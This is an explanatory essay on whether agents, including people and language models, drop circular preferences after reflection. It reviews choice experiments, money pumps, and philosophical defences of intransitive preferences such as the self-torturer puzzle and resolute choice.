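Comparing five plans in pairs takes ten choices. Only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers contain no loops, so a student who tossed a coin for every pair would produce at least one loop 88 percent of the time. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later started with loops in 38.1 percent of their sets of ten choices. By the end of the second session, the figure was 5.3 percent. Over the two sessions, the program showed these students 591 loops, and they revised 72.9 percent of them.

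Those numbers are weaker evidence that reflection removes cycles than they seem, because a ranking from best to worst can't contain a cycle. A student who really preferred the plans in a circle, but ranked them to be helpful, would count as having removed the cycle.

The students who refused to rank the plans mostly didn't defend their loops either. In 46 percent of refusals they said they didn't know what they preferred, in 15 percent that the plans were equally good, and in 14 percent that ranking them was too hard. The form didn't list "I prefer them in a circle" as an answer, though students could write in a reason. Few did, and most of those said they were tired or the task was difficult. Some of the loops may therefore have come from gaps in the students' preferences, like those of the woman with two job offers.

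The start of the second session is more informative, because the students were again choosing between pairs and had not yet seen a ranking screen. The table gives the average number of formats, out of three, in which a student's choices contained a loop.

| | Before reconsidering | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second session | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Most of the loops had come back within a few weeks. The remaining improvement, from 1.1 to 0.8, might be the beginning of the habit that Byrnes describes. It might instead be the result of practice, since no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing its conflicts.

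The students' choices also became a little more stable. Their answers to the same questions matched across the two sessions 68.1 percent of the time at the start of the sessions and 72.2 percent at the end. There would be no reason to expect this rise if they had resolved their conflicts arbitrarily each time, so reconsidering seems to have moved them slightly towards the same preferences on both occasions. The figures cover all the choices in the experiment, so they don't measure how consistently anyone repaired a particular loop.

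Before making their choices, the students had read about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine feeling this way about some choices. Their own choices contained hardly more cycles than those of the other students (the correlation was 0.07).

### Dropping the choice or dropping the principle

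An agent that accepts transitivity and then finds a loop in its choices could decide that the choices were wrong, or that it doesn't accept transitivity after all. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people both options. They first asked 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted certain rules to choose lotteries for them. Under the transitivity rule, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. The lotteries paid up to $30, and any decision could be the one that determined a person's payment.

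In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, 83 percent of participants accepted the transitivity rule, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Only 11 percent accepted the opposite rule, under which that person prefers C to A, completing a cycle.

Of the people who accepted transitivity, 43 percent violated it at least once when they went on to choose between lotteries themselves. Across all six principles in the experiment, people who had accepted a principle broke it about as often as those who hadn't (30 percent of the time against 24). Accepting a principle did not bring people's choices into line with it, much as Broome's account of reasoning would lead us to expect.

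Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each rule they had accepted alongside the choices that conflicted with it. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

| Response | Conflicts with transitivity (41) | Conflicts with the opposite rule (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% | 23% |
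| Dropped the rule and changed choices, or made changes that still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

The right-hand column is the best evidence that people weren't just obeying the screen. If they had been, some would have changed their choices to form a cycle when the opposite rule called for one, but nobody did. However, the percentages are based on only 41 and 22 conflicts, and Nielsen and Rehbeck picked lotteries that were likely to cause violations, so the results may not hold for everyday choices.

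People may have left some conflicts unresolved because resolving them was tiring. Across all the principles, they left 31 percent unresolved at their first opportunity and 40 percent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33 to 65 percent.

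Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one principle at a time. People were reliably more willing to revise their choices to fit a principle than to fit its opposite for only two principles, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second says that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. They then tested the second principle in a new experiment with 451 people and confirmed the original results, with smaller effects. They didn't retest transitivity, so that result still depends on the original 110 people.

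### Violations that survive argument

People are much less willing to give up some other violations of decision theory. Suppose a draw has 100 tickets. The safe option pays a million euros whichever ticket is drawn. The risky option pays five million on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11, and a million on tickets 12 to 100. Many people take the safe option. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the risky option.

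This pattern, which the economist Maurice Allais made famous, violates the independence condition described earlier. The two problems differ only in tickets 12 to 100, and in each problem those tickets pay the same under either option. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an argument against their choices, then let them choose again. Violating independence was still the most common response. Benjamin and colleagues recount a second experiment, in which people read arguments on both sides and rated the one against independence as more compelling, although most of them obeyed independence in the Allais problem.

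The original study used hypothetical choices and a small sample, but Humphrey and Kruse got much the same result in 2024 with 147 people and real payments. Before reading any argument, 60 people violated independence. After they all read an argument for obeying it, 32 of them changed their choices to obey it. The other 87 people read an argument for the Allais pattern, and 33 of them stopped obeying independence, so the total number of violators went from 60 to 61.

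So an argument can change many people's choices without showing that the new choices are better. The experiments on transitivity are one-sided. Nielsen and Rehbeck included an opposite rule that required a cycle, but they gave no reason for wanting one. A fairer test would be to show people with consistent choices an argument for a rule that produces cycles, and count how many switch. One such rule is to ignore small differences, which one of Tversky's students called reasonable.

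Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, took from Slovic and Tversky the idea that the better people understand a sound principle, the more they will follow it. If that is right, transitivity has a stronger claim on people than independence does, but it is also easier to understand. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated principles even when someone points them out. If so, someone who keeps a choice that violates a principle has not necessarily rejected the principle.

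One kind of inconsistency also persisted in the retirement experiment. Some students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had earlier passed up a safe plan. They did this in 13.9 percent of the possible cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end, while other kinds of inconsistency fell sharply. Like Maurice, these students may have felt that the earlier offer made a real difference. The persistence of this inconsistency also suggests that students didn't simply remove every conflict the experimenters showed them.

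### Losing real money

None of the people in these experiments lost anything by making circular choices. But Chu and Chu (1990) used real money pumps in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, and people whose preferences had made them vulnerable stopped reversing those preferences.

A preference reversal here means choosing one bet over another but putting a higher price on the one rejected. Suppose a woman can have a 90 percent chance of 4 euros or a 30 percent chance of 14 euros. She chooses the safer bet, but values it at 3.50 euros and the riskier one at 4.50. A trader can sell her the riskier bet for 4.50 euros, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 3.50, which leaves her with no bet and one euro less than she started with.

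The trader can repeat this until she changes something, but that needn't be her preference between the bets. She could stop the losses by lowering her price for the long shot to 3.50. The conflict also doesn't prove that she had a circular preference to begin with. She might rank the bets consistently when choosing and consistently when pricing, but pay more attention to the size of the prize when asked for an amount of money. In that case, she learns from the pump to set prices more carefully.

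People can also learn to avoid reversals without being exploited. In one experiment with repeated auctions, people reversed their preferences in the first round even when real money was at stake, but by the fifth round their bids generally agreed with their choices. Five rounds of setting prices individually did not have the same effect, which suggests that the feedback in the auction mattered as well as the repetition. In another experiment, people who first watched a series of lotteries being played out no longer showed the reversals.

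Byrnes's argument depends on the machine learning a habit that carries over to new conflicts, since a machine that had to lose money separately on each cycle would take a very long time to remove them all. The retirement experiment offers some evidence of such learning. Most of the returning students faced different sums of money in the second session, and they still made fewer inconsistent choices between formats than they had at first. But the plans had the same structure as before, so the learning only had to carry over to similar choices.

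### Practice, pressure and noise

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of recent experiments on whether people regard violations like these as mistakes. The experiments differ in how well they separate the effects of reflection from other explanations.

Practice alone seems to make people somewhat more consistent. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman (2021) in which people made the same 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them, without being told that any were inconsistent. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement with expected utility theory, their average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. Extra time can help too. When Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019) let people update a choice over 20 seconds, adding an inferior option swayed their first choices but not their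 final ones. Neither experiment counted cycles, but both suggest that people become more consistent even when nobody points out their conflicts.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much pressure students felt to change their answers by asking them to reconsider choices that already agreed. The students changed these only 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for choices that conflicted, so being asked to reconsider rarely made them change an answer. The check doesn't show how they would have reacted if a screen had wrongly told them that their choices conflicted. It also covered only conflicts between formats, and no student with a consistent ranking saw the screen about loops.

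Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better control, but they didn't work equally well everywhere. In an online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 31 percent of conflicts with it, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent of conflicts with that. Some must have been confused, inattentive or just doing what they thought the screen suggested. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. Changing a choice to fit a principle is therefore not always a sign of deeper reflection.

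When people choose in circles less often after reflecting, noise is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. By the formula given earlier, someone with a consistent ranking and an error rate of *e* chooses in a circle with probability *e*(1 − *e*). If taking more care cuts their error rate from 30 to 10 percent, their rate of circular choices falls from 21 to 9 percent, even though their preferences haven't changed.

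For someone with a real cycle, more care has the opposite effect. They choose in a circle if they make no errors or if they get all three pairs wrong, which has probability

(1 − *e*)³ + *e*³.

Suppose someone has circular preferences among three options and chooses between each pair, with an independent probability *e* of error each time. Their choices will form a loop 37 percent of the time when *e* is 0.3 and 73 percent of the time when *e* is 0.1. So if loops become rarer when people only take more care over each pair, most of those loops probably came from errors. If loops become more common, some people probably had circular preferences that their errors had been hiding.

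Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the variance of students' errors fell by about 70 percent between the start of the first session and the end of the second. But their statistical model assumes that every student has consistent preferences, so it counts any departure from them, including a real cycle, as error.

The students' explanations suggest that correcting errors was only one reason they changed their choices. When they changed choices that conflicted between formats, they said 46 percent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 percent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. In the latter cases, reconsidering may have created a preference rather than revealed an existing one.

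To separate these explanations for cycles, researchers could start with people who repeatedly choose in the same cycle, like those Ranyard and colleagues identified, since random errors are unlikely to cause such a pattern. They could show half of these people their cycles and give the other half the same amount of practice, then test everyone on new options without asking for a ranking. If only the first group had fewer cycles, it would be hard to attribute the drop to practice or noise.

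### Do models become more consistent when they reason?

Language models should be easier to test. Many can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without this step. She can repeat the question as often as she likes without showing the model its earlier answers.

Benjamin and colleagues describe two similar studies of people, who wrote down their reasons before choosing between options that the researchers had framed in different ways. The effect of the framing disappeared in Miller and Fagley (1991), but only shrank in Sieck and Yates (1997), where it remained in all three experiments. But writing out reasons can make people worse at other tasks, such as puzzles that need a flash of insight.

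*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that language models' failures become more incoherent the longer the models reason or act. This sounds like evidence that reflection makes cycles worse, but "incoherent" has a different meaning here. The measure divides a model's errors into bias, which remains when one averages over many attempts at a task, and variance, which is the scatter between attempts. In its simplest form,

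incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A model with a perfectly stable circular preference would give the same answers every time, so its answers would have no variance, while the answers of a model with one consistent ranking and a lot of random error would vary a great deal. The measure also requires a correct answer to compare the model's attempts with, and many questions about preferences have no correct answer.

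Incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. Suppose a model without reasoning has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, which makes its incoherence 20 percent. If reasoning reduces both to 1, incoherence rises to 50 percent, even though total error falls from 10 to 2 and the model's answers vary less.

A model may reason at length because it is stuck, in which case the difficulty of the task causes both the length and the scatter. The fairer comparison is to vary how much reasoning the same model is allowed on the same tasks. When the researchers did this, more reasoning made the models' failures slightly more coherent.

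The paper also covers combining several attempts at a task, which reduces variance. Like repeating questions to the stamp collector, this would remove loops caused by random error but leave a stable cycle in place.

Whether reasoning makes a model's preferences less circular is still an open question. These results can't replace a direct comparison of cycles with and without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment doesn't provide that comparison either, because all their models had to answer without reasoning.

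Either result is plausible. Reasoning could lead a model to consider more aspects of each option, which removed the cycle in the travel example. But if the model reasons about "train or plane" and "coach or train" separately, it may find different considerations in each case and justify every preference in the cycle.

Reasoning about a single pair is also not the kind of reflection that Byrnes's argument relies on. The students in the retirement experiment saw all the plans in a loop on one screen. A model that considers one pair at a time, with no record of its other answers, cannot detect a loop, however long it reasons. An experiment on reflection would have to show the model its own earlier choices and then test it on new options.

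Training a model to give consistent answers could reduce cycles without the model examining its preferences. Success would therefore support the prediction that designers will remove cycles, but not the prediction that machines will remove their own.

Pressure would be a problem with models too, since a model that drops a choice when a user calls it inconsistent may only be agreeing with the user. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rule would make a good check. A researcher would tell a model with consistent choices that its choices break a rule requiring circular preferences, and see whether it gives them up as well.

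## Which circular preferences might survive reflection?

Reflection can't remove a cycle that the agent never notices, and an agent that does notice one may decide to keep it.

### Cycles that go unnoticed

Byrnes predicts that machines will have fewer circular preferences as they learn and think more, but he allows that the remaining ones may just be harder and harder to notice. The numbers make this plausible. A machine with 1,000 options has

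1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to compare, and

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples that could form a cycle.

If the machine has a strict preference between every two options, it can check for cycles by counting how many others each option beats, without inspecting every triple. Its preferences contain a cycle exactly when two options have the same count. Working out the preferences is the hard part, because the machine has to think about two options for each of the 499,500 comparisons.

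A machine that relies on the choices it happens to make will have compared only some of the pairs. Suppose it has compared one pair in a hundred, picked at random. It will have made all three comparisons in about one triple in a million, or 166 of the 166 million triples. If 1 percent of all triples are cycles, the machine has about 1.7 million cycles, but it will have made all three choices in only one or two of them, and those choices may have been months apart.

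A machine will compare some pairs of options more often than others. One that books travel will often compare trains with coaches, but may never compare a train with a dinner service. It is most likely to find cycles among options it often compares, so the cycles it keeps will mostly involve options it rarely or never compares.

A machine has little reason to look for circular preferences that its choices never bring into conflict. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It chooses between A and B this year and between B and C next year, but never between C and A. The cycle then does it no harm. Searching for the cycle would take time, and removing it might mean giving up a preference that the machine uses.

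This would change if someone else searched for cycles. An adversary with a copy of the machine could ask the copy all 499,500 questions, find a cycle of three options, and arrange for the original to face all three together.

### One outcome under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks something close to a cycle can be rational even when the agent is fully aware of it. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy is leading a fleet to Troy when the wind drops. A prophet tells him the goddess Artemis wants him to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

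Bermúdez calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical". He agrees that ordinary cycles are irrational, but he thinks we have preferences between outcomes under particular descriptions, and Agamemnon can rank these without a loop:

following Artemis's will > failing the fleet > murdering Iphigenia.

The shopper who preferred yoghurt to an apple under only one of its two labels had preferences similar to Agamemnon's. But people usually give up choices like hers when they see that both labels describe the same thing, whereas Agamemnon knows from the start that his two descriptions do.

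In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, Dohrn (2024) examines Bermúdez's argument for this view. Bermúdez holds that some reasons have their full force only under the description that brings them to mind. If Agamemnon weighed everything neutrally, those reasons would move him less, so he couldn't always combine them into one overall preference. Bermúdez also requires that the descriptions not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs.

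He also thinks a second description can be useful. Someone may prefer another drink to a clear head in the morning, but prefer "having resisted temptation" to the drink. If she thinks of the clear head in this second way, she can refuse the drink without acting against her preferences.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on Bermúdez's argument, and he answered them in *Frames and rationality* (2022). Several critics deny that Agamemnon's preferences conflict as Bermúdez describes. Lau's *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* reads them as preferences that hold when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Similarly, Agamemnon can generally prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter and still make the opposite choice, all things considered.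 In the drink example, Lau says that resisting temptation was always part of the outcome, so someone who values it only after redescribing the outcome had undervalued it before.

In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) also think that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between their aspects. In *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, Fisher (2022) objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions fit the same outcome, so it is hard to maintain that he has preferences only about the descriptions.

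Pettigrew, in *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022), offers two other accounts. As Dohrn reports them, if preferences record which act Agamemnon thinks is better, he thinks neither is better. If preferences instead explain what he does, he shifts from one consistent set of preferences to another.

Dohrn asks what evidence could show that an agent has two opposite preferences at once. Shakespeare's Macbeth wants to keep faith with King Duncan but also wants his throne, and he murders Duncan. The murder is evidence that Macbeth preferred killing Duncan to sparing him. Bermúdez takes Macbeth's later regret as a sign that he also had the opposite preference. But Dohrn points out that Macbeth could feel regret because his preferences had changed, or because he still had a wish he had overridden.

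Both sides accept that mixed feelings can survive reflection. We could test whether a circular preference also survives by seeing whether the agent keeps paying to switch. Suppose a seller charges Agamemnon to change from failing the fleet to following Artemis's will, then reminds him that this means murdering Iphigenia and charges him to change back. If he pays every time, his preferences cost him as much as a real cycle would. If he stops paying, he has settled on one act and only his reluctance remains.

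### Lunch for two, four or six dollars

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, defends real cycles. In his example, Fred can have a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca, an Italian veal dish, for $6. He hardly notices a difference of $2, but a difference of $4 matters to him. Baumann gives numbers for how much better or worse each change would be for Fred:

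| Change | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca. Around this cycle, the taste figures add up to zero, but the money figures add up to 0.797. Spending $2 twice subtracts 0.002 in all, while saving $4 at once adds 0.799.

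Baumann argues that an agent can rationally have circular preferences if it cares about at least two things and at least one of them is "non-linear", as money is for Fred. He contrasts Fred with Kurt, who prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana, although he cares only about taste. Kurt seems irrational because nothing explains his cycle, whereas Fred's results from two ordinary facts about how people choose. Since most important choices involve several considerations, Baumann thinks rational cycles may be common.

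Baumann rejects the suggestion that Fred should rate each lunch separately and choose the one with the highest rating. He thinks no such ratings exist, because an option is desirable only in comparison with another, and we can compare only two at a time.

He says the money pump is by far the most common objection to views like his. He replies that a rational person would stop trading once they saw what was happening, so the fault lies in the trading, not the preferences. He also thinks the objection assumes that people can always avoid circular preferences, which is the point in dispute.

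Fred can stop trading, but only by turning down a lunch that he prefers to the one he has, so he needs a reason that his pairwise preferences don't provide. He needs one even if nobody is trying to exploit him, because he is hungry and all three lunches are within reach.

It is also unclear whether Fred's preferences would survive a closer look. Once he sees that he has valued the same $4 at both 0.002 and 0.799, he may decide that one figure is wrong. Some people defend such choices when they see them, as one of Tversky's students did, but most participants in the experiments on transitivity changed theirs.

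### A thousand small steps

Cycles made up of very small steps may be especially hard to remove. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back down.

He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the higher one and the extra money. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million, but he is in so much pain that, as White (2017) explains, he would give back all the money to turn the device off. His preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings:

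1 > 0, 2 > 1, 3 > 2, …, 1,000 > 999, and 0 > 1,000.

The self-torturer can see the whole cycle before he touches the dial, and each preference in it still looks sensible. Andreou uses the case as a model of procrastination, in which each delay seems better than starting work but the delays together ruin the project. Duncan MacIntosh goes further in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), arguing that it isn't irrational to have such preferences or to act on them.

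Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, deny that every pair of neighbouring settings can feel the same. They imagine that the self-torturer tries each setting repeatedly and records how often she feels each level of discomfort, because the same setting may feel different on different occasions. If these records were the same for every pair of neighbours, they would also be the same for settings 0 and 1,000. But she feels nothing at 0 and agony at 1,000, so the records must differ for at least one pair of neighbours.

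This doesn't require Alice to have unlimited powers of perception. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts can't register most small increases in voltage, but at some point a small increase will change its reading from 0 to 1. Neighbouring settings may also seem identical when Alice compares them directly, because her memory of one blends into her experience of the next.

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that she think of each step as a change in probabilities. For example, moving from setting 10 to setting 11 might raise her chance of feeling slight discomfort at any given moment from 18 to 19 percent. She can then ask whether $10,000 is worth that increase.

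Alice might answer yes every time. In a revised version of the puzzle, she admits that each step may hurt a little more but considers the increase too small to matter beside $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that she is ignoring small differences, like the employer who treated similar IQ scores as equal. They expect rational people to revise their preferences once they see where this leads.

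If the harms of the separate steps add up to the harm of the whole, and the whole harm outweighs $10 million, then at least one step must do more harm than $10,000 is worth, so one of Alice's preferences between neighbours must be a mistake. If the harms don't add up this way, as with Fred's spending, every step could be a good bargain even though the whole is a terrible one, so none of those preferences has to be a mistake.

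Suppose the harms do add up. Let each $10,000 be worth 1 unit, and let the total harm at setting *n* be *n*²/500 units. Turning the dial from *n* to *n* + 1 then does (2*n* + 1)/500 units of harm. The turn to setting 250 does 0.998 units of harm, so it is just worth taking, but the turn to 251 does 1.002, so it isn't. The best place to stop is 250, and there is no cycle.

Nobody can measure their own pain this precisely. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that this vagueness explains the puzzle. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but if it always did, five grains would be a heap. So the principle must fail somewhere, though we can't say where. According to Elson, the claim that the next turn of the dial is always worth $10,000 fails in the same way. Either there is no fact about which turn is the first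 bad bargain, or nobody can know which one it is.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman had rejected this diagnosis because the self-torturer is comparing a little more pain with a little more money at each step, not trying to find the last bearable pain. Elson agrees that this is the comparison, but replies that "worth the money" can be vague in the same way as "heap".

Baumann answers a similar charge against his own cycles by saying his argument would work even if "as good as" were perfectly precise. But in the example with exact harms, a precise comparison removes the cycle. He can avoid this result only by denying that the harms add up.

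If Elson is right, thinking harder will convince the self-torturer that at least one of his preferences is mistaken, but won't show him which. So he has to pick a setting to stop at, such as 250, even though he can't show that it is better than 249 or 251.

### Sticking to a plan

When the dial is at 250, someone will offer him another $10,000 for a turn that he can't feel. To refuse, he needs what the philosopher Edward McClennen called "resolute choice." A resolute agent chooses a plan for where it leads, then carries it out because it is the plan, even if she would otherwise choose differently. Unlike Odysseus, whose crew bound him to the mast, she remains free to take the tempting option but turns it down.

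Quinn proposed something similar for the self-torturer. On his view, a reasonable plan remains binding as long as the agent correctly foresaw what would happen later, including what he would come to prefer. When the self-torturer reaches setting 250 and prefers 251, he has learned nothing new, so he should stop as planned. If someone had invented a perfect painkiller in the meantime, he could reconsider.

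The pizza customer can avoid the upfront pump, which charged her a cent to keep her own mushroom slice, by planning to refuse all three offers. Only the last refusal goes against her preferences, because she keeps mushroom when she would rather have pineapple. Because she knows she will do this, she expects that refusing the second offer, onion, will leave her with mushroom, which she prefers. She can therefore refuse to pay the cent and expect to keep the same slice for free.

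Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open should affect a choice rules out resolute choice, in which an agent follows her earlier plan even when she now prefers something else. A resolute agent also needs some way to act against her current preference, and philosophers disagree about how she could. This may be easier for a machine, because its designers could give a stored plan priority over its current preferences.

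Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023) defends both having circular preferences and acting against them. As Thoma explains, Andreou's rule against ending up in a worse class than necessary doesn't help the self-torturer decide about any one turn of the dial, because no single turn takes him from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly just okay. Andreou therefore applies the rule to the whole series of choices. To deal with money pumps, she adds the principle that an agent should never end up with something that differs from another available option only by being worse in one respect. The customer who has paid a cent to get back her own slice violates this principle, even if she thinks every slice on offer is great.

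Thoma agrees with much of this but questions whether Andreou needs categories such as "good" and "terrible". Preferences alone may be enough once we judge a whole series of choices. Under the rule about covered options described earlier, an agent must not end up with an option if another one beats both it and everything it beats. The self-torturer prefers setting 10 to setting 1,000. If he also prefers 10 to 999 and to every other setting that 1,000 beats, then 10 covers 1,000, and he must not end there.

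Andreou considers it arbitrary to let an agent settle for something it likes less than another available option, but forbid it from ending up with something it likes less than what it started with. Thoma replies that the rule about covered options isn't arbitrary in this way, because it already requires the same thing in a single choice from three options.

An agent can make a plan of this kind instead of removing the cycle. The customer who plans to keep her mushroom slice still has her circular preferences. Unlike someone who has adopted a ranking, she can act on all of them in shops that offer only two toppings. But if she planned to follow one fixed order of toppings in every future choice, she would behave exactly like someone with a ranking.

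Plans also give an agent less reason to repair a cycle. Byrnes expects agents to change because their preferences work at cross-purposes. If a plan prevents that, the agent can keep its preferences and lose nothing except the effort of planning. The plan protects the agent only while the agent remembers it and meets the situations it was made for. A new copy of the machine, started without the stored plans, would have the same cycle and could lose money to a seller who exploited it.
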